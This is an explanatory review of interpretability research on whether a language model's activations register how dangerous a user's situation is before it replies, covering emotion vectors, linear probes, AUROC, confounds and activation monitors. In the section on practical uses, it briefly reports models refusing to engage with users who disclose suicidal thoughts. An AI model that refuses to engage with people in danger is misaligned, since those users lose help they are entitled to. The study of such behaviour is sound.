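# Testing whether a language model registers how serious a user's situation is before it replies

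## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model computes a very large set of intermediate numbers while it processes a user's message, before it produces any of its reply. Some researchers look in those numbers for a measure that rises with the danger the user is in. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a pair of messages that differ in a single digit. In both, a cheerful user reports having taken Tylenol, a brand of the painkiller paracetamol, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1000 mg in one message, which is safe, and 8000 mg in the other, which is life-threatening.

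For the model to have registered that difference before replying, some measure taken between the end of the message and the first word of the reply must be higher for the 8000 mg message. It must be higher because of the danger, and not merely because an 8 is a different symbol from a 1. Finding a measure that rises is easy, since different inputs almost always produce different numbers and a researcher with thousands of them to choose from can find some combination that goes up. Most of the work is in showing that the danger caused the rise. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the same research, reports that a measure for the concept "afraid" rose with the claimed dose in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

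"Registered" is used narrowly here and does not imply feeling or human-style understanding. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) sets a similar standard for the word "encode" in its work on cause-and-effect questions. A simple readout of the model's internal state must recover the right answer, and it must give the opposite answer when a small edit to the prompt reverses the truth. Control readouts of the same form, built from nonsense prompts or random directions, must do no better than chance.

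### What the model computes before it replies

A model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how this works in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer takes in the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. They call the running total the residual stream. After layer ℓ it equals the embedding e plus whatever the layers so far have added:

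h_ℓ = e + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

An activation is this list h_ℓ for one token at one layer. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba used in several of the studies below, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation. A 100-token message therefore yields 2,800 activations, or about ten million numbers.

Information moves between tokens through a part of each layer called attention, which in these models lets a token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. In the Tylenol pair, every activation before the changed digit is therefore identical in the two messages. The word "Tylenol" comes after the digit, so no activation at the digit can separate an overdose of paracetamol from a harmless amount of something else. Only later tokens can combine the number with the drug. The last input token is the only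 one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. In a chat, this pre-response token is usually a piece of formatting, such as the colon after "Assistant".

The model also processes the whole message before it writes any of the reply. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025), a paper on running models efficiently, describes a prefill stage, in which all the prompt's tokens go through every layer before the first output token appears, and a decode stage, in which the model generates the rest of the reply one token at a time. An activation at the pre-response token can therefore reflect the full message but not any written part of the reply. However, the model picks the first token of its reply from the final activation at that same position, so the answer also begins to form there.

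### Turning an activation into a score

An activation is thousands of numbers, so a test needs a rule for reducing it to a single number for severity. Most of the rules in use start from a direction, a fixed vector d with as many entries as the activation, along which researchers expect some property to vary. A common way to compute d is to average the activations for texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction this way in *Risk and Refusal*, using harmful and harmless instructions. Sofroniew and colleagues computed directions they call emotion vectors from short stories about characters who feel a given emotion.

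Two scores compare an activation h with a direction d. Write h · d for the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖h‖ for the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then:

projection = (h · d) / ‖d‖

cosine = (h · d) / (‖h‖ ‖d‖)

The projection measures how far the activation extends along the direction, while the cosine measures only how closely the two point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1.

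A linear probe is a close relative that learns its own direction. It is a small separate model: researchers give it activations with labels, such as "hazard" and "benign", and fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that the following output matches the labels as well as possible:

probe output = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes of this form to detect medical hazards in patient messages.

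To illustrate how the scores behave, suppose each activation has three numbers. The direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and the probe uses the direction's values as its weights, with an offset of −4.4.

| Activation | Projection | Cosine | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose: (1, 2, 2) | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Dangerous dose: (3, 2, 6) | 6.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Safe dose, every number doubled: (2, 4, 4) | 4.4 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

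All three scores rank the dangerous dose above the safe one. In the last row, doubling the safe activation doubles its projection and raises the probe output from 0.10 to 0.50, but leaves the cosine unchanged. If a researcher reports only a projection, readers can't tell whether the activation turned towards the direction or only grew. The middle entry of the direction is zero, so changing the second number in an activation doesn't affect its projection. Projections onto real directions likewise leave out most of what an activation contains.

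Most of these studies use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score separates dangerous messages from safe ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Suppose three dangerous messages score 6.6, 5.0 and 2.0, and three safe ones score 2.2, 1.5 and 0.9. The dangerous message scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

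The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks messages, so it can be high even when the score would work poorly in practice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a probe with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. When false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes messages, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The AUROC also compares just two groups, so it cannot show whether a score rises from mild to grave danger within the dangerous group.

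### What severity is, and what it is easily confused with

Severity means how much harm the user faces in the situation described, regardless of wording or tone. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses four levels for posts about suicide, from a passing mention with no sign of personal risk up to an attempt or imminent danger, and matches each level to the response a clinician should give. A yes/no flag doesn't record these degrees of severity. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two upper ones well, with an F1 of 0.86 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1.0 is perfect). But its F1 averaged 0.40 for the exact level, because it put far too many posts in the top category.

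How serious a user's situation is and how the user feels about it are separate matters. In one prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user who took 8000 mg of Tylenol feels wonderful. In another, a user who has had sharp chest pains for weeks is sure they are nothing serious. A third user is fed up with writing a boring quarterly report but is in no danger.

Severity also differs from the harmfulness of a request. A person who discloses suicidal thoughts is in danger but may not be asking for anything harmful, while a person who wants help with a fraud may be safe. Models can confuse the two. Goel and colleagues derived a refusal direction from generic instructions that excluded everything about suicide and self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures of suicidal thoughts two models would refuse to engage with, at AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.93. Krishnan and colleagues similarly distinguish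 grading how harmful a text is to publish from grading the risk to its author. The "high-stakes" label of McKenzie and colleagues is broader still, covering any conversation in which a model's output could have serious consequences, including for people other than the user.

Finally, the seriousness of a situation is distinct from the words used to describe it. Krishnan and colleagues contrast "I wish I wasn't here", a passive wish, with "I have the pills and picked a night", which describes a plan and the means to carry it out. Neither contains the word "suicide". Dramatic words can also describe a minor situation. In one low-stakes example from McKenzie and colleagues, friends deciding where to have dinner are described as starving and waiting in agony.

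Severity labels are judgements, and experts do not always agree on them. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) used 60 medical cases sorted into four levels of urgency, and half had two acceptable answers. A probe whose output differs from the label by one level is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Rival explanations for a score that rises with severity

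Dangerous messages tend to differ from safe ones in several ways, and a probe can pick up any of them. A surface cue is a feature of the text that correlates with severity but isn't severity itself. Four of the five explanations below are surface cues. The fifth is the planned reply, which is information in the activations about what the model is about to say.

| What the score may be tracking | What would tell it apart from severity |
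|---|---|
| Particular words | Matched texts that share their vocabulary while only one describes a serious situation |
| The size of the number | Prompts in which a larger number makes the user safer, where a severity score should fall |
| The user's tone | Calm accounts of grave danger set against distressed accounts of trivial trouble |
| The source or style of the text | Serious and harmless cases by the same writers in the same format |
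| The planned reply | Readings taken while the model is still processing the message, or prompts that fix the reply in advance |

The source of the text is an easily overlooked confound in the data of Basu and colleagues. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A score based only on whether a case was physician-written or a real patient message would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Their probes reached 0.98 at the best layer, so source alone cannot explain the whole result. But the probes already reached 0.96 at the first layer listed, where a model has done little to combine the words into a representation of the situation. This suggests that wording and style account for much of the result.

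McKenzie and colleagues also had trouble with telltale words in the training examples they first had a model write. They had to rebuild the process and filter out examples whose labels were obvious from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

The Tylenol pair rules out most of the alternative explanations in the table, because both messages have the same vocabulary, tone and source. The size of the number and the planned reply remain. The planned reply is hard to separate from registering the danger, because a model that is preparing a warning has presumably already processed something about it. Still, a score that tracks the warning would also rise if a model warned out of habit whenever a medicine came up. It would stay low if the model had registered an emergency but was about to answer badly, which is when an independent measure would be most useful.

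### Why the answer matters in practice

One use of these probes is to monitor conversations. OpenAI reported in 2025 that more than 1.2 million users a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan and colleagues cite this figure alongside a California law, in force since January 1, 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods. Probes suit this task because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that they use about six orders of magnitude less compute than a second language model that reads every conversation, and propose them as a first filter that passes uncertain cases on for further checking. A filter that had learned to detect alarming words or an anxious tone would miss a cheerful message about an overdose, and a test set in which serious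 messages also sound serious would not reveal the problem.

The other use is to diagnose why a model answers a person in danger badly. The model may not have registered the danger, or it may have registered it and failed to act on it. Ding and Zhang similarly divide wrong answers into those with no internal signal and those with a signal that the answer does not express. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the replies of the model whose probe reached 0.98 flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% on a more careful reading.

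The two failures call for different repairs. Goel and colleagues told eight models what a post about suicide contained, which should help if the problem is noticing. With these labels, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, refused to engage with fewer Reddit posts (1.2% of replies, down from 12.9%), but the share of its replies that an automated judge flagged as risky rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Clinicians' instructions on how to respond, given without the labels, significantly lowered the flagged share in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets. These models therefore needed more than a description of the post to respond safely.

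A bad score can also come from the test itself. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes three models that scored between 0% and 24% on an emergency when they had to pick a lettered option, but recommended the emergency department when they answered in their own words.

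## Building a measure of severity from a model's activations

A researcher can get a direction for severity in two ways. One is to reuse a direction computed for another purpose, such as an emotion vector for fear, and check whether activations extend further along it when a message describes more danger. The other is to label messages by severity and train a probe to predict the labels. Because the probe is trained for this task, it will often separate serious messages from harmless ones more accurately. But a positive result with a reused direction is more convincing, since nobody fitted that direction to the test messages.

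### How Anthropic computed its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "desperate" and "calm", and 100 story topics. For each combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories about a character who feels the emotion. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Most topics are everyday social situations, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or a student's scholarship application failing. None mentions a drug or a dose. Because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, differences between emotions can't come from the choice of topics.

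The team then ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations. Let h_t be the activation at token t of a story with T tokens, at some fixed layer. The average for the story is

a = (h_50 + h_51 + … + h_T) / (T − 49)

The average starts at token 50 because the emotion should be apparent by then. Next, they averaged a over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. Call the result m_e for emotion e. The raw emotion vector is its difference from the mean over all 171 emotions:

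v_e = m_e − (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_171) / 171

The subtraction cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as the style of short fiction.

The raw vectors sometimes responded to things other than emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant exchange information without any feeling, and computed the principal components of the model's activations on them. These are perpendicular directions c_1, c_2, … of length 1, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. The team kept the first k components, just enough to explain half of the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lies along them:

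d_e = v_e − (v_e · c_1) c_1 − … − (v_e · c_k) c_k

Most results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A message's score for an emotion is the projection of its activation onto d_e, or the cosine between the two.

Suppose there are only three emotions and each activation has three numbers. The averages over stories are (5, 3, 4) for afraid, (1, 3, 1) for calm and (0, 3, 1) for happy. Their mean is (2, 3, 2), so the raw vector for afraid is (3, 0, 2). Subtracting the mean removes the second number because it is the same for every emotion. Now suppose the neutral dialogues vary mainly in the third number, which grows with the length of a text. The component to remove is then (0, 0, 1), and removing it leaves a cleaned vector of (3, 0, 0).

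| Activation | Projection onto raw vector | Projection onto cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Long message, safe dose: (1, 4, 6) | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Short message, dangerous dose: (2, 4, 3) | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With the raw vector, the safe message scores higher only because it is long. The cleaned vector ranks the two messages correctly.

The cleaning made less difference in practice than in this example. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold with the raw vectors, and that the cleaned vectors probably still contain some confounds. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and the cleaning removed 18% of the vectors' variance.

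The vector for "afraid" is measured against the average of 171 emotions rather than against calm or neutral text, so a projection of zero doesn't mean an absence of fear. Only differences between prompts are easy to interpret. The vectors also overlap heavily. In Hollowell's replication, the cosine similarity between the "afraid" and "scared" vectors was 0.987, so a rise in both is only slightly stronger evidence than a rise in one.

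Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors on twelve user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The messages generally matched the vector for the intended emotion. The team also computed which output tokens each vector favours. The top tokens for "afraid" included "panic" and "terror".

Two replications suggest that the recipe works on other models. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories. The direction along which the 171 vectors differed most correlated with human ratings of each emotion's pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Anthropic's study. The layer two-thirds of the way through the model, 31 of 46, was in a band where the arrangement of the vectors barely changed from layer to layer. *Gemotions*, a project on the newer Gemma 4 31B that used 171,000 stories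 from a Gemini model, also found that pleasantness was the main axis at all 11 layers it covered. Neither replication tested drug doses, so they support the recipe but not the reported rise with the Tylenol dose.

### Whether the training stories name the emotion

If the stories about fear contained the word "afraid", the resulting vector might detect little more than that word. Published accounts disagree about whether Anthropic's stories named their target emotions. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), which introduces test texts free of emotion words, lists them among the corpora that do. *Gemotions* and Hollowell both describe a ban on naming the target emotion.

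Anthropic's appendix supports the two replications. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model never to use the emotion word "or any direct synonyms of it", and to convey the emotion only through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Anthropic did not release the full set of stories, but Hollowell generated stories with the same prompt and model and read 300 of them. None contained its own emotion label or an obvious variant of it, and 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Keeman's classification is therefore mistaken with respect to the emotion's own name.

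The ban on synonyms was less effective. The appendix prints five stories for each of twelve emotions. In one "calm" story, the character's posture is "relaxed", and in one "sad" story, a character remembers a girl's "devastated face". Sofroniew and colleagues caution, in a passage Keeman quotes, that their probes may be biased toward "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

Physical symptoms are a bigger problem for a test of severity. All five printed "afraid" stories describe bodily signs of fear, such as a tight chest, a racing heart or shaking hands. A user who reports a medical emergency may describe the same symptoms, and the "afraid" score could rise because the wording resembles those stories. The cleaning step is unlikely to remove this overlap, because the neutral dialogues avoid emotionally charged topics and so contain few such descriptions. The Tylenol prompts avoid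 the problem because they mention the same symptom, back pain, at every dose.

Word meaning also accounts for part of the vectors' structure. Hollowell found that much of the arrangement of the emotions was already present in the token embeddings, which represent words without context. The correlation with human ratings of pleasantness rose from 0.48 in the embeddings to 0.72 at layer 31, and the correlation with ratings of arousal (how agitated or activated an emotion is) rose from 0.18 to 0.67. A vector built from stories that omit the emotion's name can therefore still depend partly on vocabulary.

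### The high-stakes probe and its training data

McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe is an earlier example of training on labels. It reads activations at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest.

McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to generate the training data. It wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, across many fields and types of user, and then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send. It varied their length, language and style, and gave them a casual, polite, vulnerable or angry tone. GPT-4o got the same instructions about tone for both situations in a pair. In one pair, a coastal community pleads for help against illegal chemical dumping, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school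 composting project. About 8,000 messages remained after filtering.

These pairs are much less closely matched than the Tylenol pair. In another example, a user asks for help assessing whether a dam will fail and adds that lives are at stake. In the low-stakes counterpart, a user asks which features to include in a new park. The two messages differ in subject and vocabulary, and the first user says outright how serious the situation is.

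The filter for telltale words mentioned earlier used a bag-of-words classifier, a lexical baseline whose predictions depend on which words a message contains but not their order. "Crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, and "delightful" indicated low stakes. The classifier labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so words alone could explain most of the labels.

On other datasets, the activation probe did far better than a similar classifier based on word statistics. It had therefore learned more than a list of words, but single words could still cause errors. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious message.

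### Combining scores across tokens

Each token in a message has its own activation. Let z_t = w · h_t be the probe's score at token t of a message with S tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling these scores into one.

| Pooling method | Score for the message |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z_1 + … + z_S) / S |
| Maximum | The largest z_t |
| Last token | z_S |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average of z over 40 neighbouring tokens |
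| Softmax | Σ p_t z_t, with weights p_t proportional to exp(z_t / 5) |
| Attention | Σ p_t z_t, with weights p_t proportional to exp(q · h_t), where q is a second learned vector |

The weights p_t add up to 1. If a message has four tokens with scores of 0, 0, 6 and 0, the mean is 1.5, the maximum is 6 and the last-token score is 0. The maximum is therefore sensitive to a single alarming word, while the last-token score is useful only if the model has gathered the relevant information at that position.

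Probes that used attention, softmax or mean pooling worked best, and the last-token probe was consistently poor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. With false alarms limited to 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%.

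The probe did unusually badly on a dataset of social media posts about mental health, one of the closest to the situations of interest here. It raised false alarms on short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" More generally, adding labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it noticeably, and as few as 32 helped. This suggests that what a probe learns from synthetic messages alone is partly specific to those messages.

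### Later probes for stakes and urgency

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained new probes on a sample of the same synthetic data. They used activations from layer 20 of 32 in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared logistic regression, the type of linear probe described earlier, with a probe based on the difference between the mean activations of high-stakes and low-stakes messages.

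On held-out synthetic messages, the probes had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996. On real conversations between people and an AI assistant, each probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower. Logistic regression with mean pooling did best on these conversations, at 0.774, and the difference of means with the same pooling reached 0.737. The two last-token probes did worst, both at about 0.69.

McKenzie and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.95 on the same conversations with their 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference. However, when McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.887 over the six outside datasets, only 0.03 below the 70B model. Other differences between the studies, such as the smaller training sample, probably matter too.

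The weak last-token results don't rule out reading activations at the pre-response token. Bajwa and Poesio left out the chat template's formatting tokens, so their last token was the end of the conversation's text. The pre-response token comes after that text and has a different role in the model.

Other work has focused on the probe's form. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists several refinements to simple linear probes, including attention and moving averages over tokens.

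Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the labels closest to severity, which were urgency levels. They trained probes to predict whether going to an emergency department was an acceptable answer for each of 60 medical cases, as it was for 28 of them. The inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Across three models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 when applied to the case description. The researchers tested each case with a probe trained on the other 59. This guards against memorisation, but the probes could still be detecting vocabulary that emergencies have in common, and 60 cases is a small sample.

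### From two classes to ordered grades

McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. They discarded messages rated 4 to 7, along with those whose ratings were uncertain, then labelled ratings of 1 to 3 as low stakes and 8 to 10 as high. They therefore trained the probe to separate two extremes rather than to predict ratings on a scale.

This was a reasonable choice for a monitor. When two of the researchers rated the same conversation, their scores differed by 1.7 points on average, so labels in the middle of the range would have been unreliable. But an AUROC for two groups can't show whether a score tracks degrees of severity. A score that rises by one point with every level would reach an AUROC of 1.0 on these data, and so would a score that is 0 for all ratings up to 3 and 1 for all ratings from 8, although the second can't distinguish an 8 from a 10.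 The evaluation datasets have the same gap in the middle, so they can't show which kind of score the probe produces.

A probe for ordered grades uses the intermediate levels as well. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, built such probes for 22 open models. The property in question was how strongly research supports a medical claim, in four grades from very low to high. For each claim, the probe estimates the probability p_k of each grade k. If r_k is the rank of the grade, from 1 to 4, the expected grade is

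s = r_1 p_1 + r_2 p_2 + r_3 p_3 + r_4 p_4

If grades 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for instance, s is 3.0. The formula treats the steps between grades as equal. It can also hide uncertainty, because s is 2.5 whether a claim's probability is split evenly between grades 1 and 4 or between grades 2 and 3.

The study also derived a single direction for the grade through ridge regression. This method looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise

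Σ (w · h_i + b − r_i)² + λ ‖w‖²

where h_i is the activation for claim i and r_i is its rank. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly. A direction for severity could come from the same formula, with levels of danger in place of grades of evidence. The four-level scales for suicide risk and medical urgency described earlier would provide suitable labels.

Ordered labels alone did not produce a good measure. Tayebi Arasteh reports a median AUROC of 0.718 across the 22 models, averaged over the four grades. The median rank correlation between score and grade, which is 1 when the order is perfect, was 0.37. A classifier given only words and character strings did better (AUROC 0.789), and adding the activations did not improve its result for any model. The grades came from three independent rating systems, and a probe trained on two was at chance on the third (AUROC 0.52).

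Part of the problem was that claims with different grades tended to come from different sources and have different styles. Evidence strength may also be harder to probe for than danger, because a short claim rarely indicates how many trials support it, whereas a message that gives a drug and a dose contains most of what is needed to judge the risk. The result shows that a probe can recover an ordered scale in every model tested while relying mostly on vocabulary, though it doesn't show that a probe for severity would fail.

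### Why a direction never trained on doses is stronger evidence

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 20 prompts that differ only in the dose. Because the probe has thousands of weights, some choice of weights will almost always fit any 20 labels exactly, even random ones. Testing the probe on new doses would show whether it had only memorised the labels. But if larger doses were always more dangerous in the training prompts, the probe may have learned the size of the number rather than the danger, and it would still pass this test.

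The entries of an emotion vector can't be adjusted to fit the doses, because Sofroniew and colleagues fixed them using stories that have nothing to do with dosage. If the "afraid" score rises with the dose, the activations must have moved along a direction that separates stories about frightened characters from stories about other emotions. Those stories are unlikely to differ in the size of the numbers they contain, so the model more plausibly connected the dose with a threat.

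The advantage depends on the researcher naming the vector and the expected change before looking at the scores. Activations often change gradually as a number grows, so even a random vector's scores may change steadily with the dose, and they are about as likely to rise as to fall. Someone who computes 171 vectors and then reports those whose scores rose will nearly always have something to report.

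If the score on a borrowed direction such as "afraid" stays flat, the model may still have registered the danger along another direction, since fear and severity are different. A trained probe searches all linear directions for the one that fits best. If it fails with enough varied data, that is better evidence that no simple linear signal exists at the layer and token tested.

The emotion vector is persuasive because its training data contained no doses. A researcher could combine the two approaches by training a probe on severity labels for messages that also contain no doses, such as those about house fires, stranded hikers and unsafe buildings, and then testing it on overdoses. The dataset of McKenzie and colleagues would need pruning first, since at least 317 of its messages concern medicine, healthcare or well-being. If the probe's output rose with the dose, that would be evidence that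 it measures danger across domains, without using fear as a proxy. Such transfer is difficult, as the failure across rating systems in Tayebi Arasteh's study shows, so a negative result would not establish whether the model had failed to register the danger or the probe had learned something too specific to its training topics.

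## Choosing the token and layer, and separating what was understood from the planned reply

A direction gives a score for every token at every layer, so a researcher must also choose which token and layer to use. The pre-response token is a natural choice, but the model also begins to form its reply there. If the "afraid" score rises with the reported dose, the increase may reflect either the user's danger or the warning the model is about to give, and for most messages both explanations predict the same score.

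### How much of the reply is present before it begins

The planned reply matters because activations at the end of a prompt can hold information about more than the next word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, using four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions. They recorded the activations that produce the first token of the reply, let the model write the whole reply, and trained small neural networks to predict properties of the reply from those activations. The six properties included the reply's length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal featured in a story and the option the model chose after explaining its reasoning. The first word alone doesn't settle any of these. The networks beat chance on all six, and still did so on prompts from other datasets.

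Some of these results may reflect information about the prompt rather than a plan. A maths problem that needs eight steps usually gets an eight-step solution, so a network could predict the number of steps from the problem's difficulty. The choice of animal is harder to explain this way, because the request leaves it to the model. The work still shows that a planned reply is a realistic explanation for a score at the pre-response token.

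### The end of the user's message against the pre-response token

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to separate what the model understood from the reply it planned, using eight prompts in which the user's feelings differ from those a suitable reply would express. One user has decided to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep, another has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and a third has learned that honey never spoils. Each prompt ends with "What do you think?" They read the emotion vectors at the full stop before that question and again at the colon after "Assistant".

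The scores at the two positions correlated at only 0.11. The "loving" score rose between the full stop and the colon in all eight prompts, whatever the user's mood. The team then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion scores over them. Scores at the colon correlated with those of the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the full stop. An emotion vector read at the pre-response token is therefore largely a forecast of the reply's tone.

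Eight situations is a small sample, even though each one supplies scores for several emotions. The researchers also picked prompts in which the user's and the assistant's emotions should differ, which lowers the correlation between the positions. The correlation would probably be higher for ordinary messages, such as good news that calls for congratulations.

The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If the full stop and the colon correlate at 0.11, and the colon and the reply at 0.87, the highest possible correlation between the full stop and the reply is

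0.11 × 0.87 + √((1 − 0.11²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.59

This is exactly the reported value. Either the two positions together account for almost all the variation in the reply's scores, which would be surprising, or the 0.11 comes from a different set of scores than the other two figures. The contrast between 0.87 and 0.59 doesn't depend on which is true, but the 0.11 deserves less weight.

### What changes from layer to layer

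Sofroniew and colleagues also examined the Tylenol pair across the model's layers. In both messages, the user begins "I feel really great right now" and then gives the dose, which differs in one digit. The drug's name, a remark that the pain has gone and the request for more all come after that digit.

At the digit, emotion scores show no clear systematic difference in the early layers. In later layers, a difference grows as the model combines the dose with the surrounding words, and the "terrified" score is higher for 8000 mg. This difference appears on the user's own tokens, before the reply, then peaks sharply at the pre-response token, again in late layers.

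The rise on the user's tokens is the better evidence that the model registered the danger. The user sounds delighted, so Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the "terrified" score to the model's assessment of the situation rather than to the emotion the user expresses. The model is also still processing the user's text at that point. This weakens the explanation that the score reflects a planned reply but doesn't rule it out, because a model can compute information on earlier tokens that only becomes useful once the reply starts. The peak at the colon is larger but less informative, because the researchers link it to a reply that is about to express concern or reassurance. The dose series with many steps, covered in the next section, has readings only at this colon.

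Two other comparisons show why the layer matters. In one, a user says things with their partner have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. Early layers differ at "hard" and "good" but barely at all in the shared sentence, while late layers still differ there. In the other, a user says they are or aren't feeling a certain emotion. At the emotion word, early layers give similar scores to both versions, and the score for the negated version drops to near zero only by the late layers. A severity score from an early layer would probably be similar for "I didn't take the pills" and "I took the pills".

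A score that works equally well at every layer may be picking up surface features of the text. The hazard probes of Basu and colleagues had AUROCs above 0.95 at all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, which fits the earlier suspicion that they relied heavily on wording and style. A score that depends on combining a number with a drug should be poor in the first layers and improve in later ones.

A score that rises with depth could still reflect the planned reply. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured the cosine between the last token's activation and a "harm" direction at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for harmful requests stays near zero until about layer 8 and then climbs to 0.4 or more, while for harmless requests it stays around zero on average. The authors interpret this as harmful intent becoming clearer with depth. But chat models usually refuse harmful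 requests, so a refusal forming at the last token could produce the same curve. The authors also fitted a separate direction at each layer to distinguish harmful from safe prompts, so the scores don't all measure the same thing.

At the pre-response token, late-layer activations probably reflect the planned reply more than what the model understood. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, the emotion scores at the colon before the reply differed most in later layers. That training changes how the model answers, so the largest differences should appear where the activations reflect the answer.

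### Present-speaker and other-speaker directions

An emotion score at the pre-response token may also reflect the emotion of a different party than the researcher intends. To study this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each party its own randomly chosen emotion. They then computed four sets of directions, one for each party's emotion on the human's tokens and one for each party's emotion on the assistant's tokens.

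The direction for the human's emotion on the human's tokens was very similar to the direction for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's tokens, and both describe the present speaker. The two directions for the party who isn't speaking also resembled each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the present-speaker directions. The same pattern appeared when the team replaced the labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither kind of direction is specific to the user or the assistant. The original vectors from the short stories were closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other pair.

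| Token | Present-speaker direction | Other-speaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | Emotion in the user's own text | Emotion in the assistant's turns |
| Pre-response token | Emotion in the coming reply | Emotion in the user's turns, perhaps mixed with a reaction to it |

At the pre-response token, a story-based "afraid" vector mainly reflects the planned reply. To measure the user's fear at that position, a researcher should use an other-speaker direction. Neither direction measures how serious the situation is. The Tylenol user is cheerful, so an other-speaker "afraid" score that tracked only the user's feelings should stay low even at 8000 mg.

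The "terrified" score on that user's tokens doesn't fit neatly into the table, since the present speaker is happy. The story vectors must respond to more than the speaker's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues say these vectors track the emotion concept relevant to the current text and the text likely to follow. A message that mentions a huge overdose may simply be more likely to continue in an alarming way, but the model would still have to connect the dose with danger for that to raise the score.

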